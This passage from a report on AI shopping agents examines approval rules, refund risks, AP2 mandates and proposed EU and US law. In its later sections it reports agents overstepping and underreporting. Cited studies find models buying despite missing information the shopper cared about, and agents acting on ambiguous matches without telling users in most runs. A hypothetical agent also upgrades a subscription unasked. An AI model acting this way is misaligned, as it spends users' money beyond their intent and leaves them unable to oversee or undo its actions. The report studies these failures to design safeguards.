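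Suppose a user signs an Intent Mandate on Monday telling the agent to buy two concert tickets, at up to $150 each, when sales open on Friday. On Wednesday the user learns that they have to work the night of the concert, but they forget about the mandate. On Friday the agent buys two tickets at $140 each. The record proves that the user approved the limits and that the purchase stayed within them. It doesn't help the user get back the $280, and the seller can use it as evidence if the user disputes the charge.

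Buying in the user's absence is most useful for things that may sell out within minutes, such as tickets. Tickets are also among the purchases that buyers are least likely to be able to undo, so a developer who allowed advance approval only for refundable goods would exclude one of its best uses. Sending the user a reminder on Thursday would be a better safeguard for this purchase, because the user could still cancel the mandate.

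An Intent Mandate can also require that the purchase be refundable, which makes reversibility part of the rule. For the concert, the agent would then probably buy nothing. The condition works better for a hotel. With a limit of €250 and a refund requirement, the agent would pass over the €200 non-refundable room and take the flexible one at €230. But requiring a "refundable" purchase doesn't set a deadline or a maximum fee for cancelling. A room that the user can cancel only until tonight might meet the condition, and so might one whose owner doesn't intend to pay refunds.

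If the agent breaks the conditions, the mandate is more useful to the buyer as evidence for a claim against the agent's provider or under American Express's planned protection. Luitel notes that AP2 can show the limits the user approved and the information each company received, but doesn't determine who bears the loss.

The protocol also doesn't specify how long companies must keep this evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. If a provider deleted its records after a month, a US credit card user could lose the evidence before the 60-day deadline for disputing a billing error.

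Luitel's proposal would have the provider keep the user's original words and turn them into limits that other companies' software can enforce. The user would see and approve those limits before the agent starts. The provider, the shop and the payment service would all use the same reference number for the task, and the shop would check the limits before taking payment. In the shirt example, the shop would refuse the order because the limits include "no purchase".

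That would be better than any refund, because the user would have nothing to return. But it depends on shops taking part, and it can't stop a purchase that meets the stated limits but still disappoints the user.

| Rule | When the user approves | What the rule depends on | Do refund terms matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | At every purchase | Payment | No |
| Delegated wallet purchases (planned) | In advance | The user's earlier instruction, with limits such as amount, category or period | Not among OpenAI's examples |
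| ChatGPT app permissions, set to "Allow read actions" | Before a change | Whether the action changes anything | No |
| A dot's sign-in to a website | Before the session starts | Access to the account | No |
| Claude for Chrome, as of August 2025 | Before purchases and other high-risk actions | Type of action | No |
| Google's agent in Chrome, as of December 2025 | Before payments, messages and similar steps | Type of action | No |
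| AP2, user present | When the basket is ready | Payment | No |
| AP2, user absent | In advance | The user's earlier instruction | Yes, if the user requires a refundable purchase |

### Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

So far, the companies that make shopping agents have mostly decided when the agents ask for approval. Article 26 of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on November 11, would give that choice to consumers. They could require approval for every contract the agent makes, for some based on criteria such as price, or for none. They would keep their consumer rights whichever option they chose.

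The last part matters most for refunds. A consumer who let an agent buy a coat without asking could still withdraw from the purchase within 14 days, which would largely settle whether people lose this right when software places the order. But the same consumer would still have no right to withdraw from a concert ticket purchase, because this part keeps existing rights without adding new ones.

Price is a poor guide to what consumers could lose, though it would be an easy criterion for them to understand. Suppose someone asks to approve everything above €100. The agent would ask about a €120 coat, which costs between €6 and €13 to send back in the earlier example. It would buy a non-refundable €90 train ticket without asking, and if the date is wrong, the user loses all €90. With a criterion based on the right of withdrawal, the agent would ask about the ticket but not the coat. That criterion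 would annoy people who buy a lot of cheap goods that can't be returned, such as fresh food, so it would work best with a minimum price.

Much would depend on how companies present the three options. A provider could make "never ask" a large green button and hide the others in a menu. Article 10 of the proposal might prevent this, because it would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, while a similar rule in current EU law covers only online platforms.

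The proposal would require approval in one case unrelated to refunds. If a product is aimed at minors, or the trader knows that minors use it, the trader would have to turn off paid virtual currencies for minors by default, and they could be turned on only with a parent's approval. Article 14 would also require traders to show the real-money value of items priced in such currencies, so an agent buying things in games could show the user a price in euros instead of "800 gems".

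These rules will not apply soon, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the act, and it would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. The blog calls that period short for a law that requires companies to redesign their interfaces. As a regulation, the act would apply directly, without needing the national laws that delayed the withdrawal button in Belgium. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

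Current EU law on unfair commercial practices covers traders outside the EU that target EU consumers, and the European Commission says the proposal carries over the substance of that law. So an American agent provider probably couldn't avoid the new rules by staying in California. British consumers wouldn't benefit directly, because the regulation wouldn't be part of UK law.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) gave their first reactions on the day of the proposal. They left open whether the proposal can protect consumers well when AI agents are involved, and whether it respects technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favour or single out a particular technology.

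### Records of authority in the United States

American proposals have focused on proving what the user allowed. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. As Luitel describes it, the bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one whose authorization from the user is transparent, documented, limited and revocable. These agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do for users.

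"Revocable" could mislead a shopper here. The user can revoke the agent's authority to prevent later purchases, but doing so doesn't reverse purchases the agent has already made.

The bill would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority and ways to keep records that others can audit. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records from the user's request to the final result. In the shirt example, the provider, the shop and the payment service could each produce an accurate record, and still nobody might be able to show that the purchase broke the user's instruction.

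NIST had already begun work on the identity and permissions of agents. In a draft concept paper from February 2026, it asks how an agent can prove its authority and connect that authority to a person. But NIST proposes to start with agents inside organizations that can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, which for a shop include a customer's shopping agent. It may take up agents that serve individuals or the public later.

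The CFPB has no rule or guidance on AI agents, so an American whose agent buys without asking still depends on the agent's settings, the seller's return policy and dispute rules that regulators wrote for human buyers.

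## Which steps should need approval if purchases are treated as reversible?

Current shopping agents mostly pause at payment, regardless of the refund terms. A developer who treats purchases as reversible can remove many of those pauses, because the user can cancel later. But the riskiest steps may then be ones that involve no payment, such as choosing a cheaper rate that can't be cancelled.

### Three designs at one checkout

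Suppose an agent is booking three nights at a hotel. The room costs $520 at a non-refundable rate, or $600 with free cancellation until 6 p.m. two days before arrival. The checkout page also offers a free month of the hotel's membership scheme, which then renews at $12 a month. The developer could choose one of three designs:

- Approve every payment. The agent prepares the booking and waits for the user before it pays, as ChatGPT Wallet does.
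- Approve only final purchases. The agent pays without asking if the user can cancel or return the purchase.
- Buy and notify. The user sets a budget in advance. The agent buys within it, then sends a notice with the deadline for cancelling. Amazon's Auto Buy is a narrow version, because the user also names the item.

| Step | Approve every payment | Approve only final purchases | Buy and notify |
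|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the hotel and dates | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| Agent picks the rate | No pause | Pause if it picks the $520 rate | No pause |
| Agent accepts the free month | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| Agent pays for the room | Pause | No further pause | No pause, but a notice follows |
| Free cancellation ends | No pause | No pause | No pause, though the notice gave the deadline |
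| Membership renews | No pause | No pause | No pause |

None of the designs stops the agent from accepting the free month of membership. The free month adds nothing to the first bill, and a month later the hotel charges the card without involving the agent. A user who approves every payment might notice the membership listed at $0 on the payment screen, but only if the agent shows it.

Published advice supports more than one of these designs. Yocco (2026), in *Designing For Agentic AI*, calls a preview of the agent's plan "non-negotiable" before a financial transaction of any amount. Two months later, Yocco (2026), in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, made reversibility the deciding factor, allowing an agent to take a high-stakes step on its own if the user gets a notice and an immediate Undo button. The $600 room needs approval under the earlier article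 but might not under the later one.

Both articles by Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, are about agents in general, so they don't deal with refunds. The later one also shows how easily a designer can mislabel a step. Its table of examples lists sending a draft to a client as reversible, but the sender can't take the draft back once the client has read it.

### Steps that give up the refund

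When an agent selects the non-refundable $520 room, it gives up the option of a refund before it has spent anything. Software that classifies hotel bookings as cancellable would miss this, and a spending limit would make the problem worse by favoring the cheaper, non-refundable rate. The agent should ask before choosing a rate, while the user can still weigh the $80 saving against the chance that their plans change.

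An EU buyer of a digital film can lose the right of withdrawal by ticking the box for immediate supply, and this step may come before payment. Ticking the box doesn't change the price, so a check on the amount won't catch it. An agent that relies on refunds should ask the buyer before ticking it.

Existing approval systems can exempt purchases that are hard to reverse. Amazon Business (2024) tells employees that orders above their organization's dollar threshold need approval, but that digital products and gift cards "do not go through approvals". A manager might therefore have to approve a returnable desk but not a gift card, which is much harder to refund.

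Starting a free trial that renews automatically should need approval, because the approval also covers the first renewal. When the agent starts the trial, the user owes nothing and can usually cancel. When the trial ends, the seller charges the card, and by then the user may have forgotten about the trial. The seller may not refund the charge either. Amazon's terms for Prime, for example, make the membership fee non-refundable except in the cases they list.

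Changes to an existing subscription can go wrong in the same way. Ergomania imagines a business owner who asks an agent to manage the company's software subscriptions. The agent misreads a remark about the team growing and moves a €15-a-month plan to one that costs €150. The owner notices 30 days later. Ergomania proposes a standing rule that the agent may change plans only with approval.

Letting a cancellation deadline pass is the hardest step to make subject to approval, because it happens without any action by the agent. The hotel room can be cancelled only until 6 p.m., and a confirmation system that waits for the agent to act will never trigger. The developer therefore needs a timer that triggers a prompt before the deadline, so the user can decide whether to keep the room. Yocco recommends that the interface show how long an undo will remain available, and gives a non-refundable booking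 as the example.

### One trip under each design

On June 1 at 10 a.m., a user in the United States asks an agent to arrange a weekend away from June 26. The agent finds three things to book:

- a $420 fare, sold by an airline that lets customers cancel within 24 hours
- the $600 hotel room, with free cancellation until 6 p.m. on June 24
- a $30 museum ticket for a fixed time, with no refunds.

For the buy-and-notify design, assume that the user has set a budget of $1,100 for the trip.

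| | Approve every payment | Approve only final purchases | Buy and notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, $420 | Ask | Buy | Buy, then notify: cancel by 10 a.m. on June 2 |
| Hotel, $600 | Ask | Buy | Buy, then notify: cancel by 6 p.m. on June 24 |
| Museum, $30 | Ask | Ask | Buy, then notify: no refund |
| Prompts before payment | 3 | 1 | 0, after approval of the budget |
| Spent without approval of the purchase | $0 | $1,020 | $1,050 |

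If the agent asks only about purchases that are final, the user sees one prompt, covering about 3% of the money. That isn't enough, because the rest doesn't stay refundable. The next table shows how much money the user can no longer recover from purchases they never individually approved, if they do nothing.

| Time | Approve every payment | Approve only final purchases | Buy and notify |
|---|---|---|---|
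| Just after booking | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| After 10 a.m. on June 2 | $0 | $420 | $450 |
| After 6 p.m. on June 24 | $0 | $1,020 | $1,050 |

The total for approving every payment stays at zero because the user has agreed to each purchase. The purchases are no safer, and a user who approves the wrong date three times still loses $1,050.

All three bookings can also be wrong at once, for example if the user wanted the weekend of June 19 and the agent misread the date. If the agent asks only about final purchases, the museum prompt is the user's one chance to catch the mistake before a payment. How much they can recover depends on when the agent asks. If it asks on June 1 and the user notices the date, they can cancel the fare and the room and lose nothing. If it asks on June 8, they can still save the $600 and the $30, but they lose the fare.

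The agent should therefore reserve what the user can cancel, then show the whole itinerary and ask about the museum while the 24-hour window is open. It should pay for the museum last, because if it bought that ticket first and the fare then sold out, the user would have a museum ticket they couldn't use.

### The case for approving every payment

For this trip, the case for requiring approval for every payment is very strong. It would take two more prompts than requiring approval only for the museum ticket. At the earlier estimate of $0.50 per interruption, the extra prompts cost $1 and cover $1,020 of spending. The rule is also easy to explain, and it works when the agent has misread the refund terms or can't find them.

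People's stated preferences also favor asking before a purchase. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In the paper's own study, 15 people imagined being the shopper in clothing and hotel scenarios that varied details such as the return policy, the price and how much the product page revealed. They chose the most they would let an agent do, and most of their answers were "confirm first".

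The 16 AI models in the same study were more willing to buy than the 15 human judges. They sometimes bought even when they had reported that information the shopper cared about was missing. When the seller had no ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, but the least cautious models did in 93% to 100% of cases. The models had been told that the user didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary, and two of the judges were authors of the paper. Still, a developer who wants fewer prompts shouldn't just let the model decide when to ask.

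Shimizu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that having to approve everything hands the work back to the user. This matters little for a holiday, which takes a few large payments, but much more for a household that reorders shampoo, pet food and printer ink every week. A user may also be asleep or in a meeting when a fare drops. An agent that can buy first and let them cancel later can get a price that would have disappeared while it waited for approval.

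Users also differ in what they want to approve, so an agent could learn each person's preferences. In the same study, a simple model trained on 30 to 40 of a participant's own answers predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. But what the model learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. Someone who books four hotels a year would need more than seven years to supply 30 answers, so this kind of learning suits groceries much better than travel.

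### A mixed rule

A developer can combine the designs so that the agent buys without asking first only when the user has a good chance of undoing the purchase. The rule below applies to purchases the user has authorized the agent to make. "Ask" means the agent pays only if the user approves.

```
open = purchases the user has neither kept nor had refunded

before paying for p:
    if p's refund terms are unknown or final:         ask
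    else if p renews, or gives up a right to cancel:  ask
    else if total(open) + price of p > cap:           ask
    else:
        pay for p
        add p to open, with its cancellation deadline
        send notice: item, full price, deadline, how to cancel

while p is in open:
    if the user taps "keep", or the refund arrives:   remove p
    if the deadline is near and the user is silent:   alert them another way
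```

The first condition will often apply, because many shops don't state their terms clearly enough. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) checked whether merchants' websites gave an agent enough information to decide on a purchase. All four large merchants they assessed in full left either the total price or a refund term unclear. One resort's page gave a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but had no information about tax. In a simpler automated check of 330 online stores, they could work out the full price at only 18.

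An agent that fills a basket will normally see the total before it pays, so missing refund terms are a more serious problem for this rule than a missing total. The agent would also ask the user if a shop clearly says "no refunds", but it could then explain why it is asking.

The cap limits how much the agent can spend before the user reviews its purchases. Without one, purchases that are harmless individually could add up to as much as the user's rent. The replay of recorded runs in *Can You Undo It?* didn't include a pre-approved budget, so it doesn't show how many fewer questions the agent would ask with one.

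A purchase counts toward the open total until the user decides to keep it or the refund arrives, so an agent whose purchases go unanswered soon reaches its cap and has to ask. If the total fell whenever a deadline passed, an agent with a $500 cap could spend $500 on refundable fares every day while the user was away.

With a cap of $500, the agent buys the $420 fare and sends a notice. It asks about the hotel because booking it would take the open total to $1,020, and about the museum because that purchase is final. The user answers two questions and taps "keep" once. With a cap of $1,100, they would answer one question and acknowledge two notices. Either way, they respond three times, the same number as when they approve every payment.

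If the user has to respond to every notice, the mixed rule doesn't save any decisions, but it lets the agent buy without waiting for the user. The agent secures the fare at 10 a.m., and the user has until 10 a.m. the next day to review it. This is useful when prices change quickly or the user is busy, but it helps very little when the user is holding the phone and could have approved the whole trip on one screen.

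### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on someone sending the notice, and an agent may not do it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search showed one reservation but reported two matches. By the researchers' standard, an agent may act despite such a discrepancy if it tells the user about it while the user can still undo the action.

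The researchers then gave 13 older agents a way to undo their actions. Agents that had held back before now acted more often. Twelve agents went ahead when a second reservation also matched, and 11 of them told the user in no more than half of those runs. The newest Claude and GPT models were far more careful in the main experiment, always looking up the other reservation and never acting, but the undo test didn't include them. For shopping, ordinary software should send the notice after every payment, so that the user's chance to cancel doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the purchase.

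The user may also not read the message. Opening it is weak evidence that they have checked the date, so the rule requires a tap on "keep". Without that tap, the agent has to either leave the booking or cancel it. If the agent gets 3% of purchases wrong, cancelling would undo about 97 purchases that the user wanted for every three mistakes. A second alert by text message is a better response to silence, and the user can choose in advance what happens if they miss that too.

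Some evidence suggests that people use an undo function when they have one. In the *Task-State Governance* study, 37 people supervised an agent on office and messaging tasks. With an interface that showed what they could restore, 11 of them rolled back the agent's work at least once, compared with two who used an ordinary chat interface. They also felt more in control, but their own corrections had the intended result only about half the time with either interface. A shopper who learns of a purchase from a notification has a harder job, because the people in the study were watching the agent work.

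The cap limits total spending, but many small errors can still get past it. Slickdeals, a bargain-sharing site, says an Amazon customer can have up to 200 Auto Buy requests active at once. If each were for a $25 item and a sale triggered them all, the customer would spend $5,000 in a day. A $500 cap would stop the agent after 20 purchases. But it wouldn't get anyone to return a wrong $6 bottle of shampoo, because the refund isn't worth a trip to the post office.

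Yocco suggests turning off automation for any task where users undo more than 5% of the agent's actions. This is a useful warning sign, but it misses mistakes that users don't bother to undo. If the agent gets 8% of toiletries wrong and the user returns half of those, the measured rate is 4% and the automation stays on. A "wrong item" button next to "keep" would help, because the user could report a mistake without returning the item.

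The rule also assumes that cancellation will work. In Ergomania's subscription example, the owner can't switch back to the cheaper plan on the provider's website because the plan is tied to the agent's authorization. The only way to stop that one charge may be to revoke all of the agent's permissions. Before treating a purchase as cancellable, an agent should check that it or the user has a working way to cancel, and include the instructions in the notice.

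A cancellation function that normally works can still fail if the timing is bad. *Task-State Governance* reports 18 harder tests of its system, and the only one the system failed was a rollback, because of a timing conflict. A similar problem could occur if a shop starts packing an order while the agent is cancelling it. The rule therefore doesn't count a purchase as reversed until it has been refunded, even if the agent has requested cancellation. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), judges watched videos of agents trying to repair damage and similarly had to ignore any attempt that the agent didn't complete.

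Ergomania proposes escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the user or an automated check accepts the goods. If an agent orders the wrong chair, escrow would protect the user far better than a notice. It probably wouldn't work for the fare, since an airline has little reason to hold a seat for weeks without being sure of payment.

A user who returns purchases too often can lose their recourse altogether. A household that lets an agent make 20 purchases a month would have about seven mistakes a year at an error rate of 3%, but about 43 at 18%. Amazon doesn't say how many returns are too many, so the agent can't calculate how many are left. The developer could make the agent ask more often as returns build up. The agent should also cancel mistaken orders before dispatch whenever it can, which saves the seller from shipping them and may count less against the user's account.

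Finally, like the expected-loss formula, the rule counts only the user's money. It would let an agent hold rooms at several hotels for the same weekend as long as the total stayed under the cap. To prevent this, the developer could allow only one open booking for each night of a trip. Otherwise hotels might cut back on free cancellation, and the agent would have to ask before booking most rooms.
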